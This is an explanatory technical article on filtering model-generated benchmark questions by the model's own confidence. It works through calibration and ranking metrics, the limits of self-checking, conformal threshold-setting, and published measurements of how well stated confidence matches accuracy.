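# Using a model's own confidence to filter the test questions it generates

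## How a confidence threshold filters generated test questions

A benchmark is a set of questions with recorded answers, and researchers compare language models by how many questions each one gets right. An item is a question and its recorded answer. The recorded answer, called the answer key, determines whether a test-taker's reply counts as right.

People used to write nearly all benchmark questions, but models now write many of them, mainly because benchmarks stop being useful. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the usual reasons in *BenchBench*: strong models soon score near the ceiling, questions leak into training data, and replacements take experts' time to write. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing contamination. By September, according to the review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the best model solved 97% of its 500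 tasks, and the ranking site vals.ai had archived it as saturated. Models can write replacements in bulk. Zheng and colleagues had a handful of models write 16,669 items in computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's beliefs.

Some of the answers that models supply with their test questions are wrong, and having an expert check each one brings back the work that generation was meant to avoid. An easier remedy is to have a model, often the one that wrote the question, rate its confidence in the answer. The filter then discards questions that score below a chosen threshold. This helps only if low confidence tends to indicate a bad question.

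### How an item can fail

The obvious fault is a wrong key, where the question is sound and one option is correct, but the key points to another. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), an audit of a multiple-choice exam that researchers have long used to rank models, lists several more. A question may have no correct option, or more than one, for instance when one option is a synonym of the keyed answer. It may also lack something a reader needs, as when it refers to an earlier question that the test does not include. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) count a missing assumption as a fault when the answer depends on it and a reader cannot infer it unambiguously from the problem.

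Such faults can badly distort a score. In the same audit, physicists reviewed the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory written by experts. They repaired 29 questions and dropped one. Under the same grading procedure, the measured accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

A sound item can still be too trivial to be useful. *RAGCap-Bench* (2025), a test of models that search for information before answering, discards any generated item on which several models all choose the same option. This rule removed roughly 70–85% of the generated items.

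Confidence is a poor way to detect some other faults. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit that checks multiple-choice tests against 19 item-writing rules from education, also looks for items that already exist online and items that a model can answer from the options alone. Both faults should raise a model's confidence. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds grading faults, which confidence in the answer key cannot reveal, such as a scoring program that accepts "4" and rejects "4.00".

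### One item through the pipeline

In *Generate-Then-Validate*, Wei, Stamper and Carvalho (2025) built this kind of filter for environmental science questions. They used Phi-2, a small Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, to both write and check the questions.

The prompt began by introducing exercises on a learning objective, which was to describe the impacts of human activity on wetlands and mangroves. Phi-2 then wrote a question about what happens when wetlands are drained and converted for agriculture or urban development. It added four options one at a time, with the earlier ones in its input: no impact on the environment, soil erosion and flooding, more biodiversity, and better water quality. Next it completed a sentence beginning "The correct answer is" with soil erosion and flooding. This became the answer key, though nobody had checked it yet. The item ended with a short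 explanation.

Wei and colleagues then used a few mechanical rules to remove duplicates, very short questions and options such as "all of the above". They shuffled the four options, because models can favour a position on the list, and added a fifth, "none of the above". In a second call to the model, they gave Phi-2 the question and options without the answer key and asked it to reply with a letter.

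A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Wei and colleagues took the probabilities of the five letters and rescaled them to add up to one. The highest of the five is the confidence score. They set the threshold at 0.9 and kept an item only if one of its original options scored above that.

Suppose the wetlands question drew 0.95 on soil erosion and flooding: it would stay. Another of their examples asks which factor contributes most to the degradation of mangroves. There the probabilities were 0.28 for climate change, 0.24 for urbanization, 0.20 for overfishing, 0.13 for pollution and 0.15 for none of the above. That item goes, whatever its key. It is easy to see how a sensible reader might hesitate too, since the answer presumably depends on which mangroves. Of the 6,043 questions that survived the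 mechanical rules, 3,426 passed the threshold, a retention of 57%. (Retention is the share of items that pass.)

The rule as Wei and colleagues state it requires a high probability on one of the original options, but it does not explicitly require that option to be the recorded key. If the second call puts 0.95 on a different option, the item gets a high score even though it is suspect. A careful pipeline compares the two answers or scores the key itself.

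The "none of the above" option may also be less effective than it seems at catching questions with no right answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports that replacing an ordinary option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration. Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was strongly biased against choosing it. When a model has this bias, a low probability on "none of the above" is weak evidence that a right answer exists.

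### Four confidence signals

Wei and colleagues calculate their confidence score from the probabilities the model assigns to the option letters. Other pipelines score confidence differently, and some show the model the recorded answer and ask it to check that answer instead of answering the question again. Most pipelines use one or more of four signals.

| Signal | What the number is | Access it needs | Sample prompt |
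|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A figure or phrase that the model writes | Text output, one call | "Answer, then give the probability from 0 to 1 that you are right." |
| Self-check probability | The probability of "True" for a proposed answer | Next-token probabilities, or many repeated calls | "Proposed answer: soil erosion and flooding. Is this (A) True or (B) False?" |
| Option probability | The probability of each option's letter | Next-token probabilities | "[Question and options a to d] Answer:" |
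| Agreement | The share of repeated samples, or of different models, that give the same answer | Text output, many calls | "Reply with one letter only", sent 20 times |

Stated confidence, which papers often call verbalised confidence, works with any model that returns text. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested it both as a number and as a phrase on a scale from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", with the phrases converted to numbers using a survey of 123 people. Stated confidence is a coarse filter. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that three recent open models kept giving the same few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones.

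Kadavath and colleagues introduced the self-check probability, which they called P(True). Computing it requires next-token probabilities, which many commercial models do not expose. Tian and colleagues avoided this requirement by asking the model the True-or-False question repeatedly and counting how often it answered "True".

Option probabilities and self-checks behave differently when an item has two right answers. Option probabilities must add up to one, so two equally good options can get at most 0.5 each and the item fails a 0.9 threshold. The item should fail, but the probabilities don't show why it did, because a model that is unsure between one right and one wrong option produces the same split. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a set-up that would distinguish the two cases. The researchers showed the model each of four options separately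 and asked for its confidence in that option alone. Two high scores on one item would suggest that it has two right answers.

Measuring agreement between sampled answers requires only the model's text output, but it takes more calls, and for open-ended questions someone has to decide when two differently worded answers are the same. Designers also disagree on whether to keep questions with high agreement. A filter for wrong answer keys keeps them, whereas *RAGCap-Bench* discards them as too easy. *Proof2Hybrid* (2025), a method for building mathematics tests, has several models judge each deliberately false statement a number of times, and keeps the statement only if the share of verdicts calling it incorrect falls in a middle range. A share above that range means the statement is easy to spot as false, while one below it suggests the statement is ambiguous or actually true.

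These signals all differ from a quality grade. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes prompts that have a model rate a text from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10 on qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and accuracy. A confidence of 0.8 in a key is an estimate of the probability that the key is right, and one can check it by counting how often the key is right over many items with that confidence. A grade of 8 out of 10 combines several qualities, so a clear, relevant, well-written item with a wrong key might well earn it. Grades can still rank items, and one can test whether right keys tend to get higher grades, but a grade of 8 doesn't by itself indicate what share of keys at that grade will be right.

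### What the number is about

Comparing a single confidence score with a single threshold conflates three issues: whether the recorded answer is correct, whether this model would answer the test question correctly, and whether the question is well posed, with enough information and one defensible answer.

A confidence threshold can discard good questions and keep bad ones. A model may lack the fact that a sound, hard question tests, so it gives the question a low score and the filter removes it. A question with a wrong answer key can also pass with a high score if the model checking it has learned the same misconception that produced the key. This is a particular concern when the same model writes and checks the questions.

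Kadavath and colleagues distinguished two kinds of confidence. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is a score they trained separately to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, without reference to a particular answer. They compared P(IK) with the share of 30 sampled answers that were correct. A filter for test questions needs something closer to P(True) for the answer key, but a pipeline that has the model answer each question afresh gets something closer to P(IK).

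A low agreement score can mean that a question is ill-posed, with more than one right answer, or that the model is mostly guessing. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) compares two questions on which a model gives 18 right answers out of 20. Asked for the active ingredient in Tylenol, the model says acetaminophen 18 times, and its agreement score is 0.9. Asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, it splits its 18 right answers between acetaminophen and ibuprofen, and the score drops to 0.3. That score is too low for someone who just wants a headache remedy, but it is a fair warning for someone building a test with one key per question, because the item has two right answers.

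A model's stated confidence also changes with the wording of the question. *HLE-Verified* (2026) repaired faulty items in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts. Models' average stated confidence rose after the repair on items whose question text had been faulty. A low score can therefore reflect bad wording, missing knowledge, or both. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that standard measures of confidence do not distinguish uncertainty caused by an ambiguous input from uncertainty caused by missing knowledge.

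Human auditors usually judge different aspects of a test question separately. In the physics audit, reviewers first decided whether the problem was well posed and the reference answer correct, and then whether the model had answered correctly. For *X-Coder* (2026), a project that generates programming tasks, people checked 150 tasks and found that 90.0% were well defined and 87.3% had a correct solution. A model can make separate judgments too. The pipeline for *QuArch* (2025), a computer architecture benchmark, uses one prompt to ask a model whether an expert would need more context and another to ask whether exactly one option is correct. Human reviewers then check the items that pass.

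### Measuring whether a score is any good

In a hypothetical example, a model generates ten test questions and gives each answer key one of three confidence scores. An expert then checks the keys and finds that seven are right and three are wrong.

| Score | Items | Right keys | Wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Calibration is how closely the confidence score matches the share of answer keys that are right. Of the keys scored 0.8, 80% should be right, but here only half are. Separation, which papers also call discrimination or resolution, is how well the score ranks right keys above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' actual values.

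Expected calibration error (ECE) puts a number on calibration. It sorts the items into bins by score, takes the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right keys, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

With one bin per score, the gaps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.16. The best possible ECE is 0. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the choice of bins affects the result. If the 0.9s and 0.8s are pooled, the scores themselves don't change, but the new bin has an average score of 0.85 and 75% correct keys, and the ECE falls to 0.08.

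The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence score $p$ and the outcome $y$, where $y$ is 1 for a right key and 0 for a wrong one. The four keys at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each. At 0.8, each right key contributes 0.04 and each wrong one 0.64. Both keys at 0.5 contribute 0.25. Dividing the total of 1.90 by the ten keys gives a Brier score of 0.19. Lower is better, and better calibration and better separation both lower the score.

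AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only how well the scores separate right keys from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right key scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) counts a tie as half. Seven right keys and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The right key scores higher in 14 pairs, ties in 5, and scores lower in 2, so the AUROC is (14 + 2.5) / 21, or about 0.79. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

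This score is far from ideal, but it is usable as a filter. A threshold of 0.85 keeps four items, all with correct answer keys, but discards three good items. A threshold of 0.7 keeps eight items, six of them with correct keys.

Now suppose the model gives all ten keys a score of 0.7. Seven of the ten are right, so the score is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0. But it is useless as a filter, because any threshold up to 0.7 keeps all ten items, including the three bad ones, and any higher threshold keeps none. All 21 pairs of a right key and a wrong key tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. Someone who compared the two scores by ECE alone would choose this one.

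The Brier score, where lower is better, correctly ranks the varied scores ahead of the constant one, but only by 0.19 to 0.21. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) gives the formula behind the 0.21 as $q^2 + a(1-2q)$, where $q$ is the constant score and $a$ is the share of right keys. The Brier score also depends heavily on that share. A constant 0.9 on a set with 90% right keys has a Brier score of 0.09, which is better than either, even though it gives every item the same score and so cannot distinguish between them.

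Some methods come close to the constant score in practice. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) compares ways of training a model to report its confidence. With few labelled examples, one method reached a low ECE but a weak AUROC because, according to the paper, it had learned little beyond the model's average accuracy. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence and agreement had statistically indistinguishable ECEs, but agreement had more than double the resolution.

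Calibration still matters to anyone who fixes a threshold in advance. If the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 in the table were 0.99, 0.98 and 0.95 instead, the ranking and the AUROC would be the same, but a threshold of 0.9 would let all ten items through. Someone with a sample of checked keys could find a better threshold, such as 0.985, but the choice is limited when a model uses only a few distinct scores. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) reports that the results of filtering on a model's own stated scores change in steps for this reason. In the original table, every threshold from 0.81 to 0.9 keeps the same four items, and anything higher keeps none.

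## What a threshold can and cannot do in theory

Two numbers determine how accurate a filtered test will be: the share of items with right answer keys that pass the threshold, and the share of items with wrong keys that pass. Call them $a$ and $b$, and let $p$ be the share of right keys before filtering. Out of $N$ generated items, $pN$ have right keys and $paN$ of those survive, along with $(1-p)bN$ items whose keys are wrong. Key accuracy, the share of items whose key is right, is then

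$$\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

The filter's contribution is easier to see in odds, meaning the number of right keys for each wrong one:

$$\text{odds after}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{a}{b}$$

Filtering multiplies the odds that a key is right by $a/b$, so the filter affects key accuracy only through that ratio. A filter that passes 90% of right keys and 45% of wrong ones gives the same key accuracy as one that passes 20% and 10%, but it keeps many more items.

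Suppose 80% of a model's keys are right, which is four right keys for each wrong one. A key accuracy of 95% requires 19 right keys for each wrong one, so $a/b$ has to be 4.75. For 99% accuracy, $a/b$ has to be 24.75. If 95% of right keys pass, the filter can reach 95% accuracy while letting through 20% of the wrong ones, but to reach 99% it has to reject more than 96% of them.

Kotte (2026) shows in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* that reducing the error rate from $\mu$ to a target $\alpha$ requires discarding at least $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$ of the answers, even with a perfect confidence score. If 80% of the answer keys are right, the minimum is about 16% of items to reach 95% and 19% to reach 99%. Any loss beyond this minimum occurs because the score ranks some wrong keys above right ones.

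That further loss can be very large. Suppose the scores of right and wrong keys follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.80. Raising key accuracy from 80% to 95% then means keeping about 38% of the items, and raising it to 99% means keeping about 3%. A threshold can achieve even less when scores bunch at the top. If 60% of wrong keys share the highest possible score, $a/b$ cannot exceed 1.7 at any threshold, so key accuracy cannot rise above 87%.

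### When one model writes and checks

Whether a model can catch a wrong answer key by answering the question again depends on what caused the error. Suppose the model multiplies 7 by 8 partway through a problem and gets 54, which makes its key wrong. When it solves the problem again, it will probably get 56, and the mismatch between the two final answers exposes the error. But suppose the model has learned the wrong date for a treaty and uses it as the key. When it checks the question, it gives the same date again, as confidently as it gives dates it has right. Sampling the answer 20 times doesn't help, because all 20 samples agree.

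Wrong keys based on stable false beliefs therefore pass about as often as right ones. If all wrong keys were like this, $b$ would equal $a$, and the filter would discard items without improving key accuracy. This can happen even if the model has no bias towards its own writing, though any such bias would make the problem worse.

A real set of items will probably contain both slips and false beliefs. Let $s$ be the share of wrong keys that come from false beliefs. Even a filter that catches every slip has $b = sa$, so $a/b$ can be at most $1/s$. If 80% of the keys are right at the start and half of the wrong ones come from false beliefs, filtering can raise key accuracy to at most 89%. To reach 95%, $s$ must be 21% or less, and to reach 99%, it must be about 4% or less. The designer usually can't know $s$ without checking keys by hand.

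More attempts do not raise this ceiling. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies systems that keep generating answers until one passes a check, such as a set of unit tests for code. Resampling cannot lower the chance that a wrong answer passes, so that chance caps accuracy no matter how many answers the system generates. Similarly, a pipeline that rewrites each rejected item until it passes can fill the test, but it does not make the passing items more accurate.

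Repeating the check has mixed effects. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) used eight language models to judge answers to MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. For a third of the 11,015 wrong answers, at least six of the eight judges accepted the answer. When a majority vote over nine calls replaced one call to a random judge, the highest precision that checking could reach fell on 61% of the problems, and its average over all problems hardly changed. This can happen because voting removes more of the errors that judges usually reject but lets through more of the errors they usually accept. A wrong answer that each call accepts with probability 0.25 passes a nine-call vote only 5% of the time, but one that each call accepts with probability 0.75 passes 95% of the time.

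Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much accuracy a model gains by filtering its own answers, which they call the generation–verification gap. In their example, a model is asked what someone earning $12 an hour makes from 50 minutes of babysitting. It gives five answers, three of them right, then accepts two right answers and one wrong one, so accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%. The model has accepted 2/3 of the right answers ($a$) and 1/2 of the wrong ones ($b$). The gap is positive whenever $a$ exceeds $b$.

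In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, almost no method of checking helped the smallest models, even though they answered a fair number of questions correctly. Using a separate model as the checker could raise or lower accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, where each answer's score was the probability the checker gave to "Correct", a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points when it checked its own answers and by 11.5 points when a 72-billion-parameter model checked them. The 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by 4.1 points when a half-billion-parameter model checked its answers.

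A model can also produce a right answer but assign a higher probability to a wrong one. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small model to compute the eigenvalues of matrices and had it produce 50 candidate solutions per matrix. At least one candidate was right for 60.4% of the matrices. The candidate the model rated most probable was right for 19.2%, slightly fewer than when the model produced a single answer.

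A checker from another model family helps to the extent that the two families make different errors. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes a test set that one model wrote and then screened in a second pass. Answers from a model of another family matched 96.5% of the 1,065 surviving keys. The other 3.5% are open to dispute, but the share of wrong keys could be higher because this comparison cannot reveal an error that both models make.

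### What happens to hard items

So far $a$ and $b$ have been averages over all items. In practice a model will tend to be less confident about hard items, including those with right keys, and this changes which items survive. Take 1,000 generated items, of which 700 are easy and 300 are hard, with these invented pass rates:

| Items | Before | Pass rate | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, right key | 644 | 95% | 612 |
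| Easy, wrong key | 56 | 60% | 34 |
| Hard, right key | 156 | 50% | 78 |
| Hard, wrong key | 144 | 30% | 43 |

About 767 items remain, and key accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%. But the share of hard items has fallen from 30% to 16%, and only 64% of the remaining hard items have correct keys. The filter also removed about 110 items with correct keys, nearly half of everything it discarded, and 78 of those were hard.

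Part of the improvement comes from a shift towards easy items. Key accuracy rises from 92% to 95% among easy items and from 52% to 64% among hard ones. If the designer generated more hard items and filtered them the same way until they again made up 30% of the test, overall key accuracy would be about 86%. So roughly four of the ten points gained came from making the test easier.

Pooling easy and hard items makes the score look better at detecting wrong keys than it is, because the score partly tracks difficulty and hard items have more wrong keys. Over all 1,000 items $a/b$ is about 2.2, but it is only 1.6 among the easy items and 1.7 among the hard ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports a related problem in which its judges' accuracy varied with task difficulty, which biased estimates that pooled all tasks. For a model that checked software fixes and was more lenient on easy issues, estimating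 pass rates separately for each issue reduced the forecast error from 5.35 to 2.74 points.

A test made mostly of easy items may no longer distinguish between strong models. The remaining hard items are the most likely to do so, but in this example a right answer would be scored as wrong on more than a third of them.

### Why recalibration does not improve the ranking

An overconfident score is easy to correct on average. A developer checks a sample of answer keys, finds that items scored 0.95 are right only 70% of the time, and replaces 0.95 with 0.70. The usual methods apply a monotonic mapping, which never reverses the order of two scores.

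*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* points out that such a mapping can correct calibration but cannot improve separation, because it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. A threshold of 0.70 on the corrected score keeps the same items as a threshold of 0.95 on the raw score. Moving the threshold therefore gives the same possible pairs of $a$ and $b$ as before, or fewer if the mapping merges neighbouring scores.

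Recalibration gives a threshold a known meaning. If a score is calibrated, items scored 0.9 or higher have correct keys at least 90% of the time on average, so the threshold is the minimum expected key accuracy of the items kept.

A badly calibrated score can still be an excellent filter. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* that, with enough data, the best score for selecting model-written labels is the true probability that each label is wrong. Any score that ranks the labels in the same order would work equally well.

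Improving the ranking requires new information, such as an item's difficulty. In the 1,000-item example, the answer key is correct for 95% of the easy items that pass and 64% of the hard ones. Suppose every passing item had the same raw score. Calibrating easy and hard items separately would turn that score into 0.95 for the easy items and 0.64 for the hard ones. A threshold of 0.9 would then raise key accuracy, but only by removing every hard item from the test.

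Retraining the model could in principle improve the ranking too, but it doesn't always. Wang and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-8B with a method that rewards calibrated confidence. Its calibration error fell, but its AUROC did not rise, because the model had only shifted among the few high confidence values it already used most often.

### Setting a threshold from a labelled sample

A designer can set a threshold without assuming that the confidence scores are accurate. An expert can check the answer keys of a random sample of the generated items, and the designer can then pick the lowest threshold above which few enough of the sampled items have wrong keys. But some thresholds will look good by luck, so guaranteeing that few keys are wrong requires a safety margin.

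Conformal risk control sets such thresholds without assuming anything about how the scores behave. Its original form requires an error measure that never increases as the threshold rises, but the share of wrong keys among the kept items can increase. Suppose ten sampled items score above 0.90 and one of them has a wrong key, an error rate of 10%. If that item is also one of five that score above 0.95, raising the threshold to 0.95 increases the error rate to 20%.

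Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to such cases. Let $\alpha$ be the largest acceptable share of wrong keys among the kept items. Each sampled item gets a cost: 1 if the filter keeps it and its key is wrong, 0 if the filter keeps it and its key is right, and $\alpha$ if the filter discards it. The average cost is at most $\alpha$ exactly when the share of wrong keys among the kept items is at most $\alpha$. The designer picks the lowest threshold that achieves this on $n$ labelled items, and the chance that a new item above the threshold has a right key is then at least

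$$1-\alpha-\frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}$$

The last term is the safety margin. $K$ is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking when one item is left out, and $\mathbb{E}[K]$ is its average value. If the score ranks items well, the error rate crosses the target cleanly and $K$ is small. $K$ can be large if the error rate stays near the target over a long stretch of the ranking, because removing one item can then move the threshold many places. In a test with 1,000 labelled photographs and a 90% accuracy target, Angelopoulos estimated a margin of only 0.006. The formula assumes that no two items have the same score, which is rarely true when a model writes its confidence as a round number.

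A finer-grained score has fewer ties, so there are more thresholds to choose from. In *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026), confidence from a probe (a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input) gave finer control over accuracy than stated confidence.

Angelopoulos's guarantee holds on average over all possible samples. A designer with a single sample may want to be 90% confident that this particular threshold meets the target, which takes more labels. Kotte compares several formulas for calculating the margin. If none of the labelled items above the threshold has a wrong key, the simplest formula requires about 600 such items to certify an error rate of 5% and about 15,000 to certify 1%. A formula that accounts for how little the errors vary requires about 140 items for 5% and 700 for 1%.

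Trying many thresholds adds comparatively little to the possible error. According to *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026), choosing among $m$ thresholds with $n$ labelled cases can push the error above the target by an amount that grows like $\sqrt{\log(m)/n}$. Going from 20 candidate thresholds to 200 raises that amount by about a third, and labelling four times as many cases halves it.

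Another approach, from *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024), is to take the labelled cases the model got wrong and count how many scored at least as high as the new output. If hardly any did, the new output is probably right. A standard statistical procedure then uses these counts to select outputs so that the expected share of wrong ones in the selection stays below the target. The guarantee holds for any model and any score, but a poor score lets fewer outputs through.

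Huang and colleagues refined this approach and tested it on models' answers to exam questions, using 1,000 labelled questions and a target of at most 10% errors. The open model Qwen3-32B got 21% of MMLU questions wrong, and the method kept 72% of its answers, of which 10.0% were wrong. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the model got 33% wrong, and the method kept 38% of its answers, of which 9.9% were wrong. By Kotte's formula, a perfect score could have kept 87% and 74%. The guarantee held in both cases, but on the medical questions the method kept only about half as many answers as a perfect score would have, because its ranking was imperfect.

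### When the items change

These guarantees all require the labelled and unlabelled items to be exchangeable, which roughly means that the labelled ones are a fair draw from the same pool. A random sample from a finished set of generated items meets this condition. The condition generally fails when a threshold is reused from an earlier set, because the topic, the prompt, or the model that wrote the items may have changed.

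Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another. They missed a 10% error target in 14 of 16 cases, and the two that met it discarded nearly everything. Adjusting the threshold along the way, using feedback on the accepted answers, also missed the target in 14 cases. A monitor given the true label of every answer, including rejected ones, met the target in all 16. To use such a monitor, a test designer would need an expert to check every answer key.

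A better generator can also invalidate a threshold. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* looked at 19 reward models, which score answers for quality, and found that wrong answers from stronger generators passed a fixed threshold more often. The difference disappeared when the researchers reset the threshold so that right answers passed at the same rate for each generator. Even an unchanged checker therefore needs to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

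A guarantee can also hold for a whole test but fail for part of it. In the 1,000-item example, a guarantee of roughly 90% key accuracy would hold, although more than a third of the hard items that pass the filter have wrong keys. Huang and colleagues describe a version that controls the error rate separately in each group. It would help here, but the designer would need enough labelled hard items, and very few hard items might pass.

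The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the labels. If another model labels the sample instead of an expert, the guarantee covers only agreement with that model, so it misses any errors that model shares with the generator.

### How good a checker has to be

Most formal work on imperfect checkers concerns training data rather than tests. Researchers study when a model can learn from examples that another model wrote and a checker filtered. Some of their results are encouraging, but not all of them apply to test items.

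The main result in Feng and colleagues uses the same two pass rates. They consider a simple classifier that learns to sort examples into two classes from filtered labels, and they let the amount of data grow without limit. The classifier becomes perfect if the share of wrong labels before filtering is below

$$\frac{1}{1+b/a}$$

and learns the exact opposite of the truth if the share is above it. This breakdown point is where right and wrong labels are equally common after filtering. Below it, right labels are in the majority, and with unlimited data the errors average out.

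By this standard, even a weak checker is good enough. The filter in the 1,000-item example has an $a/b$ of about 2.2, which puts the breakdown point at 69% wrong labels. If a generator got 60% of its labels wrong, 60% would be right after filtering, and the classifier in the theorem could still learn perfectly from them. But the same set would be close to useless as a test, because a flawless test-taker would be marked wrong on 40% of the items.

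Errors in training examples can cancel out because the learner extracts a general rule from all of them together. A test scores each answer separately, so every wrong answer key marks a right answer wrong. Adding items makes the score less noisy but doesn't change the share of wrong keys. The pass-rate arithmetic therefore applies to testing as well as training, but a mediocre checker can make perfect results possible only in training.

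The theorem also assumes that each example passes or fails independently of the others. This is doubtful for generated tests, because a model that is confidently wrong about one fact can repeat the error in many items, all of which can pass the filter.

How the generator and checker relate matters in both settings. In the classifier model, the pass rates depend on how close the generator and the checker each are to the truth and to each other, so a stronger model is not always a better checker. Feng and colleagues had Llama-2 write news summaries, then had either Llama-3 or Llama-2 itself select the best ones for further training. Selection by Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as random selection, while selection by Llama-2 produced a model better than the original. The researchers suggest that Llama-2 favoured examples that were easy to learn from. Such examples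 are useful for training, but they would leave a test designer with easy items.

A stricter check doesn't always help either. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses a regression model that learns from its own filtered outputs. The checker knows the exact error of every output and accepts those within a set tolerance. Even so, when training updates only part of the model, tightening the tolerance first improves predictions and then makes them worse. Filtering makes the examples more accurate, but it also leaves fewer of them and changes which kinds remain. The details depend on regression, but filtering test items involves the same trade-off. If a strict threshold leaves 30 items out of 1,000, a model that gets 80% of such items right will have a standard error of about 7 percentage points on its score.

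In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) study a biased checker, unlike Sheen and Zhou's, which is never wrong. In their regression model, filtering makes the results less noisy but pulls them towards the checker's assumptions. Repeated rounds of generating, filtering and retraining can improve the model at first, but in the long run it converges on those assumptions. Unless they are exactly right, progress stalls and may reverse.

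A test designer usually filters once and doesn't retrain anything, so this convergence need not happen. But even the first round of filtering favours answer keys that match the checker's mistakes, and these wrong keys can do more damage to a test than the same number of random ones. Random wrong keys lower the scores of all good test-takers by about the same amount. When the wrong keys match the checker's mistakes, models that make the same mistakes gain marks and models that answer correctly lose them, which can change which model scores highest.

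## How well stated confidence matches accuracy on questions with known answers

The pass rates in the previous section depend on how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers have measured this mostly on human-written questions. The model answers each question and states its confidence, and the researchers compare that confidence with how often its answers match the recorded answers.

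### Tests from 2022 and 2023

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Larger models' option probabilities matched their accuracy more closely, and a few solved examples in the prompt improved the match further. The models had more trouble judging whether their own answers were correct, because they tended to find those answers plausible. Solved examples helped with this too, but improved calibration more than AUROC. The models also judged an answer better when the prompt showed several other answers they had given to the same question.

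Most of these models had only learned to continue text. Chat models are also trained on people's ratings of their replies, which tends to make their probabilities overconfident. Tian and colleagues therefore tested two measures of confidence in five chat models, the confidence each model stated and the agreement among ten answers sampled from it. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated confidence was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for agreement. Both errors were larger on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, at 0.350 for stated confidence and 0.445 for agreement.

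Asking for four guesses, each with its own probability, often reduced the error much further. On science exam questions, GPT-4's error fell from 0.201 with one guess to 0.056 with four. But this would not have made a better filter, because the probabilities became more realistic without ranking the answers any better. Averaged over every possible fraction of answers kept, accuracy fell from 0.843 to 0.815.

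Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* They tested five models on eight sets of questions, including arithmetic, professional law and business ethics. Most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. GPT-4 did best, averaging an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.63. The other four had ECEs between 0.38 and 0.52, and their AUROCs, between 0.51 and 0.56, were barely better than chance.

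One of their results is a real example of the constant score described earlier. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of a set of grade-school mathematics problems and stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 0.064.

Xiong and colleagues tried five ways of asking for confidence, and none was consistently best. Measuring agreement among five sampled answers worked better, raising GPT-3.5's average AUROC from 0.56 to 0.73. The gain was much larger on arithmetic (0.55 to 0.93) than on law (0.52 to 0.66). This difference would be expected if arithmetic errors are more often slips and law errors more often come from false information the model has learned.

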